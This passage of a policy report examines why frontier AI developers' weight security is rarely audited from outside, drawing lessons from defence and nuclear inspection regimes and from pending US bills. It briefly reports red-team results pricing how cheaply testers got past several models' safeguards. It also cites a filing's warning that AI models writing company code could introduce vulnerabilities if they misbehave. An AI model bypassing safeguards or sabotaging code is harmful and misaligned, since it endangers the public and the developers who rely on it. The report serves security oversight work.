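The severity grades need definitions, which could be adapted from METR's approach. A critical exception could be one that would change the auditor's conclusion if the company left it unfixed. A significant exception would raise real doubt about the conclusion without changing it, and a minor one would do neither.

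Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Other professions often see a threat to independence when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings personally.

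### Would a list of exceptions help attackers?

An auditor can state in the public letter that "one significant exception remains open" and give little help to thieves, since anyone planning a serious attack already assumes that the target has flaws. A security chief could reasonably object to publishing details that show thieves where to look, such as the name of a vulnerable product or the location of an unguarded copy.

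The auditor can give different readers different amounts of detail. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted one. The company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

The auditor can also publish the detailed findings after a delay. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an auditor could follow a similar rule. The auditor could publish a digital fingerprint of the findings with the letter, so that when the findings came out, anyone could check that nobody had softened them in the meantime.

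Some weaknesses will remain after 90 days, such as processor vulnerabilities to physical attack that chipmakers do not plan to fix. For these, the auditor should narrow the conclusion immediately. The auditor could write, "We did not consider attackers who can open the servers," to inform readers of the limit without showing a thief how to exploit it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. Weight security is easier to audit, because an auditor can establish facts such as how many people can copy the weights. But the auditor must still judge whether the defences would stop a criminal group, and readers who never see the evidence cannot tell how good that judgement is.

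Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US listed companies. One way they suggest to judge an audit's quality is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. If the two auditors reached different conclusions, the oversight body could publish that fact without releasing the evidence.

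## What do inspections of defence contractors and nuclear sites teach?

An AI developer can limit what its auditor sees or decline to hire one, but US defence contractors and nuclear operators must let inspectors onto their premises. Officials can also withdraw the clearance or licence that a company needs to do the work. Both systems have run for decades, so they offer some evidence of what compulsory inspection can achieve.

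### How the US inspects defence contractors

Companies that handle US government secrets belong to the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order created to replace several agencies' separate schemes. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, runs it for the military and 35 other agencies. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

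To join, a company needs a sponsor, either an agency or an existing contractor that wants it for classified work. DCSA then decides whether to grant a facility clearance. Senior managers and every employee who will see secrets need personal clearances. Government investigators look into each person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and automated checks continue afterwards.

The company must also disclose its foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and major customers. If a foreign owner could influence it, DCSA can demand safeguards. The strictest include a proxy agreement, under which US citizens approved by the government run the company and the owner has almost no say. A SOC 2 audit has no equivalent. Foreign ownership is relevant to AI developers because OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised money from state-backed Gulf funds. A small stake doesn't give an investor a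 route to the weights, but an inspector could find out what information and access came with it.

Cleared companies have to run a programme against insider threats and report suspicious contacts and security violations. DCSA's guidance is to review each facility every 12 or 18 months. One official examines the company's security programme, and a specialist examines its classified computers. DCSA then rates the facility on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. If it finds serious weaknesses, it can invalidate the clearance, which generally blocks new classified contracts until the company fixes the problems. It can also revoke the clearance.

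In the 2025 fiscal year, DCSA carried out more than 4,600 reviews and recorded 815 violations. Nearly 60 per cent were "data spills", in which classified information turned up on an unclassified system, according to ExecutiveGov. Another 11.5 per cent involved improper storage. In September 2025, 1,032 known weaknesses remained open.

The number of spills is the most relevant figure for model weights, because a spill leaves an extra copy of a secret somewhere without the right protection, much like a forgotten backup of a model. Even among companies with vetted staff and regular inspections, spills happened more than once a day. Clearances do not stop every deliberate theft either. Edward Snowden had a clearance and worked for a cleared contractor when he copied NSA documents in 2013.

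DCSA also has too few inspectors for its own schedule. At 4,600 reviews a year, it would take about 2.7 years to visit all 12,500 facilities once. HSToday's *GAO* reports that the agency conducts less than 40 per cent of its required inspections. Some cleared companies keep no secrets on site, so missing them matters less. But staff in all 12 of GAO's focus groups criticised the understaffing of the centre set up to take on some of regional inspectors' work. DCSA spent $163 million on industrial security in 2025, or about $13,000 per facility, whereas a moderately thorough audit of one frontier AI developer could cost $1 million or more.

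### How nuclear plants prepare for a defined attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the attacker that nuclear sites must be able to defeat, which it calls the design basis threat. The public version describes a well-trained and determined group that may work in several teams, use vehicle bombs and have help from an insider. Sites must also withstand cyberattacks. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret.

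Nuclear power plants must prevent sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also prevent theft of material that could be used in a bomb, so their task is closer to protecting model weights.

The NRC tests the defences with mock assaults called force-on-force exercises. Attackers with laser-firing weapons try to reach a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or its spent fuel. The guards taking part try to stop them, while another shift protects the plant. Congress requires one of these exercises at each site at least every three years.

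The NRC conducted 18 of these inspections in 2025, comprising 33 exercises, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. It judged the defence effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The 91 per cent pass rate is reassuring partly because the failures show that the test can expose a weak defence. The NRC's tests in the 1990s found significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants.

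A reader could not tell from the NRC's inspection grades for 2025 that guards had failed to stop two mock assaults. The NRC carried out 162 security inspections that year, including the mock assault exercises, and made 64 findings. It graded 57 of the findings by colour, and all 57 were green, the least serious grade.

The public gets totals and general assessments. Ninety of the 95 US commercial reactors received the top overall rating for 2025, according to ANS's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), though that rating covers safety as well as security. The NRC withholds the details of serious security findings to avoid helping attackers. Congress receives a fuller, non-public account, so someone other than the operator and the inspector can read it.

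In 2004, the nuclear industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants. The following year, Congress told the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest in the exercises. A similar conflict arises when AI developers pay their own red teams.

Inspection can also weaken over time. The number of findings fell by 48 per cent from 2024 to 2025, while the number of inspections fell by only 10 per cent. The NRC attributes the drop in findings partly to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and partly to its move towards inspections focused on the greatest risks. The totals do not show how much each contributed.

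In February 2026, King (2026) asked the NRC's commissioners in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* to approve further changes, including to the mock assaults, in line with an executive order on reforming the agency. The commissioners accepted many of the staff's proposals for reactor oversight, and most took effect in July. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC has undone almost all the improvements it made after the attacks of 2001. The NRC says the changes remove duplication and unnecessary burden.

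Guards and fences are also easier for the NRC to inspect than computers. Its inspector general found in *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* that the guidance for cybersecurity inspections was unclear and that expectations for keeping up inspectors' training were poorly defined. A new inspectorate for AI developers would work almost entirely on cybersecurity.

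### Why counting works for plutonium but not for weights

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, checks that governments have not secretly diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and one of its main methods is counting the material.

Each country divides its nuclear facilities into areas and keeps accounts for each one, rather like a bank. Inspectors check the accounts, weigh containers and take samples. For a given period, the amount missing is

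*M* = (*B* + *I* − *O*) − *E*,

where *B* is the stock at the beginning, *I* is what came in, *O* is what went out and *E* is the stock that inspectors find at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 1,100, it should have 400 left. If inspectors find 397, three kilograms are missing.

A small gap between a plant's records and its measured stock may be a measurement error or residue stuck in the pipes. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. At a plant that processes 1,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent error is 10 kilograms, so accounting alone might not reveal the loss of a bomb's worth. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material between visits.

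The method works because a thief who takes 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the plant with 8 kilograms less. But a thief can copy model weights without removing them. A lab with 12 copies of a model still has 12 after a thief makes a thirteenth, so *M* is zero before and after the theft. Better measurement would not detect the theft, because none of the lab's copies are missing.

Parts of the method can still help with weights. A seal on a disconnected backup disk can show that nobody has plugged it in. A lab could also account for outgoing data rather than for copies of the weights, by subtracting every transfer it can explain from the total that left its network. This has the same weakness as the plutonium accounts. If a cluster sends out 1,000 terabytes in a month and staff can explain 99.8 per cent of it, the remaining 2 terabytes could be a whole model.

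Some proposals for an "IAEA for AI" rely on counting computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers how oversight of computing power could help assure governments that nobody is carrying out secret or insecure training runs. Inspectors can count chips much as they count plutonium, but neither their count nor a lab's own inventory of accelerators would reveal a stolen model on a disk.

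### What RAND learned from seven regimes

Mitch and colleagues based their proposals for AI on a comparison of seven US systems that make organisations protect sensitive data or dangerous sites. The systems cover nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified contracts and other sensitive defence information. The study also draws on FedRAMP.

They conclude that an effective system needs four elements: a leading body with enough authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a means of enforcement. A weakness in any one tends to leave gaps in the whole system, as several of their cases show.

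The body that enforces the US health-privacy law lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. Some of the scanning tools approved for payment-card security checks failed to detect known flaws consistently, so companies with serious security holes still received certificates. The electricity grid's industry body ran a voluntary scheme, which some companies did not fully follow, until Congress gave it the power to impose penalties in 2005.

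The legal authority behind the US security rules for chemical sites expired in 2023, so the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can no longer enforce them, even though the chemicals are as dangerous as before. By then, officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI.

| Option | How someone would check developers | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
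|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports and attack tests by government teams | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | Vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Vulnerability scans, outside audits and a public list of certified developers | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
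| Self-regulation with government help | No common check | Low | Low | Light |

The first option would cover every developer of high-risk models, including those that do not want government contracts. The second and third must attract volunteers, which makes it harder to set demanding rules. An industry body might understand the technology better, but a review of the grid's industry-written cybersecurity rules found that they omitted some recognised good practice.

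The ratings in the table are judgements about how the options would probably work. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on the security of the organisations involved to say which existing system protects best. A new system for AI could avoid this gap by publishing, from its first year, how many mock thefts succeeded and how long defenders took to notice them.

### Which lessons carry over to AI developers?

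The most useful idea to borrow is specifying the attacker that a site must defend against. At present each AI developer chooses this for itself. A regulator could publish one description for all developers, such as a team with a stolen employee login, an accomplice on the staff and at least one zero-day, while keeping the exact number of zero-days secret. Developers would then face the same test, and outsiders would know roughly what passing it meant.

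However, the nuclear model excludes the attackers that matter most for model weights. Under a rule dating from 1967, reactor operators do not have to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, which is the state's job. Anthropic's exclusion of states with new zero-days looks similar, but no public agency has taken responsibility for protecting its weights from them. A regulator that copied the nuclear model would have to decide who defends the weights against foreign intelligence services.

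Live tests can also be used on AI developers, and in one respect could work better there. Nuclear guards are warned of exercises because a surprise assault on armed people would be dangerous, but testers can try to steal a dummy weight file without warning the defenders. However, a mock assault simulates a single attempt, which is probably all that real attackers at a reactor would get. Hackers who fail can try again from another country, so the test should last for months, or the regulator should treat a clean result more cautiously.

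A right to inspect is useful only if it covers every place that holds a copy of the weights. The defence programme requires subcontractors that handle secrets to have their own clearances, and the equivalent for AI would be a right to inspect the cloud providers that run a developer's models. The NRC stations inspectors at operating nuclear plants so that they see more than what an operator prepares for a visit. It generally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

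A regulator's power to halt work gives a developer a strong reason to fix problems. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and DCSA can cut a contractor off from classified work. An order to stop training would prevent a badly protected AI cluster from producing an even more valuable model, but the existing weights would stay on its disks. A regulator would therefore also need the power to order a developer to remove copies from an insecure site.

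The nuclear testing schedule will be harder to transfer to AI. Most US reactors have been running since before 1990, and testing them every three years makes sense because the buildings hardly change. An AI developer may open new clusters and release several models in a year, so inspectors would have to return whenever weights moved to a new kind of site.

The Pentagon also has leverage that an AI regulator would lack, because it owns many of the secrets that contractors hold and is often their main customer. Losing a clearance can therefore ruin a company. AI developers own their weights and earn most of their money outside government, so the threat of losing federal contracts would worry some of them much less than it worries a missile manufacturer. This is a reason to base the inspector's powers on a law that applies to every frontier developer.

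The NRC has so few nuclear sites to cover that 18 inspections a year are enough to reach nearly all of them in three years. There are even fewer frontier developers, but each may keep weights in many data centres. An inspectorate that tried to visit every data centre could end up as overstretched as DCSA. It could instead visit the training clusters and key servers every year and choose a random sample of the rest, without announcing which.

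### What inspection powers would the new bills create?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would set up a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. None of them is law. They differ in who would carry out inspections.

The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors released as a discussion draft on 2 December, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

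These evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, but Hashim and colleagues describe their main job as testing models. Someone checking whether a model can help make a weapon may not notice that 40 people can copy its weights. The government could add weight security to the job at little extra cost, because the evaluators would already be on site. They would need different skills, and the right to see access records and cloud contracts as well as the model.

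Giving the government the power to block a model's release would do little to protect the model's weights. They would still be on the developer's servers, and may be more attractive to thieves who cannot buy access to the model.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its requirements would not apply until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The bill also has only one Republican sponsor so far.

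The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, dealt with weights more directly. It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covered the security of their unreleased weights, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they complied. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, though the developer could pay for the audit. The text also counted any unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt, which would close the gap in California's law.

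For the very largest developers, the July text added an assessment by a verification organisation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved lacked adequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Paid testers now lack this reason to be strict. But the yearly audit would check a developer against its own framework, so a developer that had promised only "appropriate" security could pass easily.

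Several narrower bills would also give officials new powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A developer could obey such an order on its own machines but could not switch off a stolen copy. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much of their research is done by AI, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Those figures could show how valuable the next model might be to a thief.

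Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release and require developers to hand over code, data and weights on request. This would give the government thorough access to the model but create another copy to protect.

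The White House may bring in outsiders before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors will check weight security only if their contracts cover the servers that hold the weights.

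## Why is there so little outside checking of weight security?

Outsiders regularly test frontier models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranked four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no all-purpose way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. They got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and for $24 in Grok's weakest area. In April, the UK AI Security Institute had published its evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking skills, which Meserole cited in testimony to Congress.

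Five leading models thus have at least one published outside result, but none has a known published result from an outside attempt to reach its weights. OpenAI has not released results from SpecterOps, and neither Hacktron nor Cathedral showed whether a thief could get from company systems to the weights. The public knows the December ratings only through press reports.

Access explains part of the difference. Anyone with an account can question a public model and publish its answers, but testing the servers behind it requires the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When outsiders do see private information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

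### Scorecards grade what companies publish

Several organisations grade AI developers' safety practices, largely from public documents. The table shows how three of their scorecards treat weight security. The update dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Scorecard | Latest update | What it grades | Treatment of weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | Nine companies, on 37 indicators | No separate indicator |
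| SaferAI's ratings | July 2026 | Companies' published safety frameworks | Part of "containment", which covers control of access to a model |
| AI Lab Watch | September 2025 | Companies' efforts to avert catastrophe | A category for preparing for extreme security |

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of seven experts gave overall grades of C+ to Anthropic, C to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and F to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of these grades is specifically for weight security. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights because they rarely disclose it, and it has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

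The index's closest measure of weight security is its grade for safety frameworks, which uses SaferAI's criteria. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. But containment is only part of one of the four indicators behind that grade, and each expert decided how much each indicator counted, so readers can't tell from Anthropic's B- what the panel thought of its protection of weights.

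*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found a median of about 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would have scored 54 per cent. Most developers could therefore raise their scores considerably by copying their competitors' promises, without changing any of their systems. The study also found many commitments too vague to check whether the company had kept them.

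These scorecards can show when a promise is missing or has been weakened, but they mostly measure disclosure. A lab with mediocre security and a detailed framework could outscore one with excellent security that published nothing. Even the fuller disclosures are short. One of Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, has about two pages on weight security out of more than 100.

Specialists can only guess how well the weights are protected. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, personally estimated that most frontier labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3 (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, because the company had not named the attackers it thought it could stop. Google DeepMind claimed SL2 without giving a justification, but the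 essay accepts the claim as "totally credible", presumably because it was so modest. Thiergart says most people regard Google as one of the leaders in security, so a low claim does not necessarily mean weak protection.

### Would a published result help thieves?

As with an attestation letter, a developer can keep the design of its defences secret and publish only a judgement of which attackers would probably fail. FAR.AI's ranking is a judgement of this kind, although it revealed to attackers which model's safeguards were cheapest to defeat.

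Publishing a bad verdict on weight security would be more dangerous than publishing one on a model's safeguards. Thieves could use it to choose which lab to attack first, and a developer cannot recall stolen weights the way it can strengthen weak safeguards. Some repairs, such as moving weights to an isolated network, could take years. These risks are a strong reason to delay a bad result or publish it in general terms, but a weak reason to withhold a good one, because news that a lab had withstood a serious 12-week attack would tend to deter thieves.

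### Who loses when weights are stolen?

A simple formula captures the Institute for Progress's argument that companies underinvest in security because others suffer part of the harm. Suppose a security measure costs *c* and reduces the chance of theft by *q*. If a theft would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *H*, a developer that considers only its own losses will buy the measure if

*qL* > *c*,

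although it would be worth buying for society as a whole if

*q*(*L* + *H*) > *c*.

In a hypothetical example, a security measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and others $9 billion, the measure is worth $200 million to everyone together but only $20 million to the developer, so the developer would not buy it.

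The difference may be largest for thefts by states. Unlike a criminal who sells access to a stolen model, an intelligence agency that uses one in secret takes no customers from the developer.

Other industries offer some support for this explanation. Mitch and colleagues studied seven security regimes and found that the bodies behind them had set them up because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. However, the explanation accounts for weak security better than it accounts for the lack of outside checking. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level would cost $1 million or more. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the price is very unlikely to be what stops it. Misuse of a model also mainly harms people other than the developer, yet developers let outsiders test for misuse risks.

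### The legal and commercial risk of a bad result

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which had to warn investors of the main risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these warnings take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warned that its own models, which write much of its code, could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems" if they misbehave. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

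These warnings describe what could happen, and they help to protect Anthropic if investors later sue. An audit finding could weaken that protection. If an auditor reported that anyone with a contractor's password could copy the weights, a general warning about possible theft might mislead investors who did not know of the report. Customers might also leave. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost trust among business customers as ways an AI model's failure could hurt investors. A leaked audit could cause several of these problems before anyone had stolen the weights.

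Companies in other industries have learned to avoid written findings. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed people who handle such cases and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report because they fear it will end up in court.

This also partly explains why models get more outside checking than servers. Users will probably discover a model's faults eventually, so the developer benefits from having someone find them first, whereas a weakness in the servers may stay unknown as long as nobody looks for it.

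However, Anthropic has said publicly since May 2025 that it doesn't claim to stop the most capable attackers, and customers have not deserted it. Mowshowitz puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. A vague admission may worry customers less than a specific finding would, or customers may not care much about weight security.

If customers did care, economic theory suggests that most labs would publish their results. Suppose auditors have graded five labs from 1 to 5, and customers assume that a silent lab is average. The labs with a 4 and a 5 publish, because silence would make them look like a 3. The remaining labs now average 2, so the lab with a 3 publishes, and then the lab with a 2 does too, leaving only the worst lab silent.

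This works only if customers care about the grades, believe them and know that each lab has one. In practice, outsiders cannot tell a lab that has no grade because it never commissioned a serious test from a lab that failed one and hid the result.

### Strong security slows research

Secret government programmes often limit each person to the information their task requires. Thiergart warns that this would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. Few frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside an isolated data centre. Thiergart also leaves open whether a developer could still run its models for customers under SL5.

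If new security controls took 20 minutes a day from each of 1,000 researchers, a developer would lose the equivalent of about 42 full-time staff. The developer may care more about that loss than about a modest risk of theft. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

An honest auditor might have to write, "Six hundred people can run code on the machines that hold the weights, because management decided that a stricter limit would slow research too much." That record would be very embarrassing for the company if the weights were later stolen. Testing a finished model creates no such record and barely disrupts the researchers' work.

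The evidence that developers avoid audits for this reason is circumstantial. The best measurements of how much security slows developers' work concern hardware, such as the 10 to 13 per cent slowdown when a lab trains a model on protected chips. No developer has published an estimate of how much its access rules slow its staff. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* says Anthropic presumably excluded some insiders from its 2025 standard because it could not meet the old one. Anthropic said it excluded them because they added little risk.

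Legal exposure and the burden on research probably do more to explain why outsiders check weight security less than they test models, because both apply more strongly to servers than to models. The shortage of skilled testers and the lack of an agreed standard add to the problem, since even a willing developer may struggle to find anyone who could give a meaningful verdict.

### How developers defend their record

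Developers can fairly reply that a lack of published checks does not mean they neglect security. According to Meserole, their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in almost three years. That is only about half a million dollars a year for each of its six members, but their own security budgets are probably much larger.

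Developers also volunteer some bad news. Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors and that some contractors had misused a key to its models. The Next Web notes that Anthropic was careful to add that nobody had taken any weights.

Meserole asks the government to clarify what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when information they voluntarily give an agency could become public. A developer that showed officials its weaknesses would reasonably want assurance that nobody could get the details through a public records request. Meserole recommends penetration tests and red-teaming as good practice, but does not propose that outsiders check weight security and publish the result.

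Developers also say they need government help to reach the highest levels of security. Thiergart agrees that industry and government would have to build SL5 together, but contrasts it with SL4 and below. The need for help therefore does not explain why nobody has published an outside check of a developer's claim that it can stop criminals.

### Who could demand proof?

**Customers** have the most direct influence, but they mainly want to know that their own data is safe. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision-makers in which 53 per cent named privacy and security as a challenge in adopting generative AI. A bank, for example, loses little if someone copies a model it uses, as long as the bank's documents stay safe.

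The US government is a customer with broader interests, and it has shown it will use its buying power. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. But that dispute was about how the government could use the models, not how well Anthropic protected them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI.

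**Insurers** often ask about a company's defences before they sell it cyber cover. But Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, can cover. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that does not cover theft has no reason to check how likely it is. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly and to require the companies that supply them with AI to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

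Investors can ask for private security reviews before they invest, but they have little reason to publish anything that could lower the value of their shares. Anthropic's filing says that after the company lists, its founders' special shares will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders could not outvote them to force an audit. Securities law may achieve slightly more, because it requires US-listed companies to state in their annual reports whether they use outside assessors to manage cyber risks, though not what the assessors found.

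Cloud providers are in the best position to insist on checks, because they hold copies of the weights and could refuse to host a careless developer's model. But a serious audit would also examine the provider's own staff and buildings. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, which gives them a further reason to keep security problems private.

Legislators have come closest to demanding proof that weights are secure. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to check their defences against a stated security goal, and the bills before Congress would add inspection powers. Neither has yet led to a public finding about the security of any developer's weights.

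Thiergart suggests rewarding developers instead, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules once they reach SL4 or SL5. Developers would want the reward as soon as possible, so this could make a good assessment result worth paying for. The government would also have to decide whose assessment to accept.
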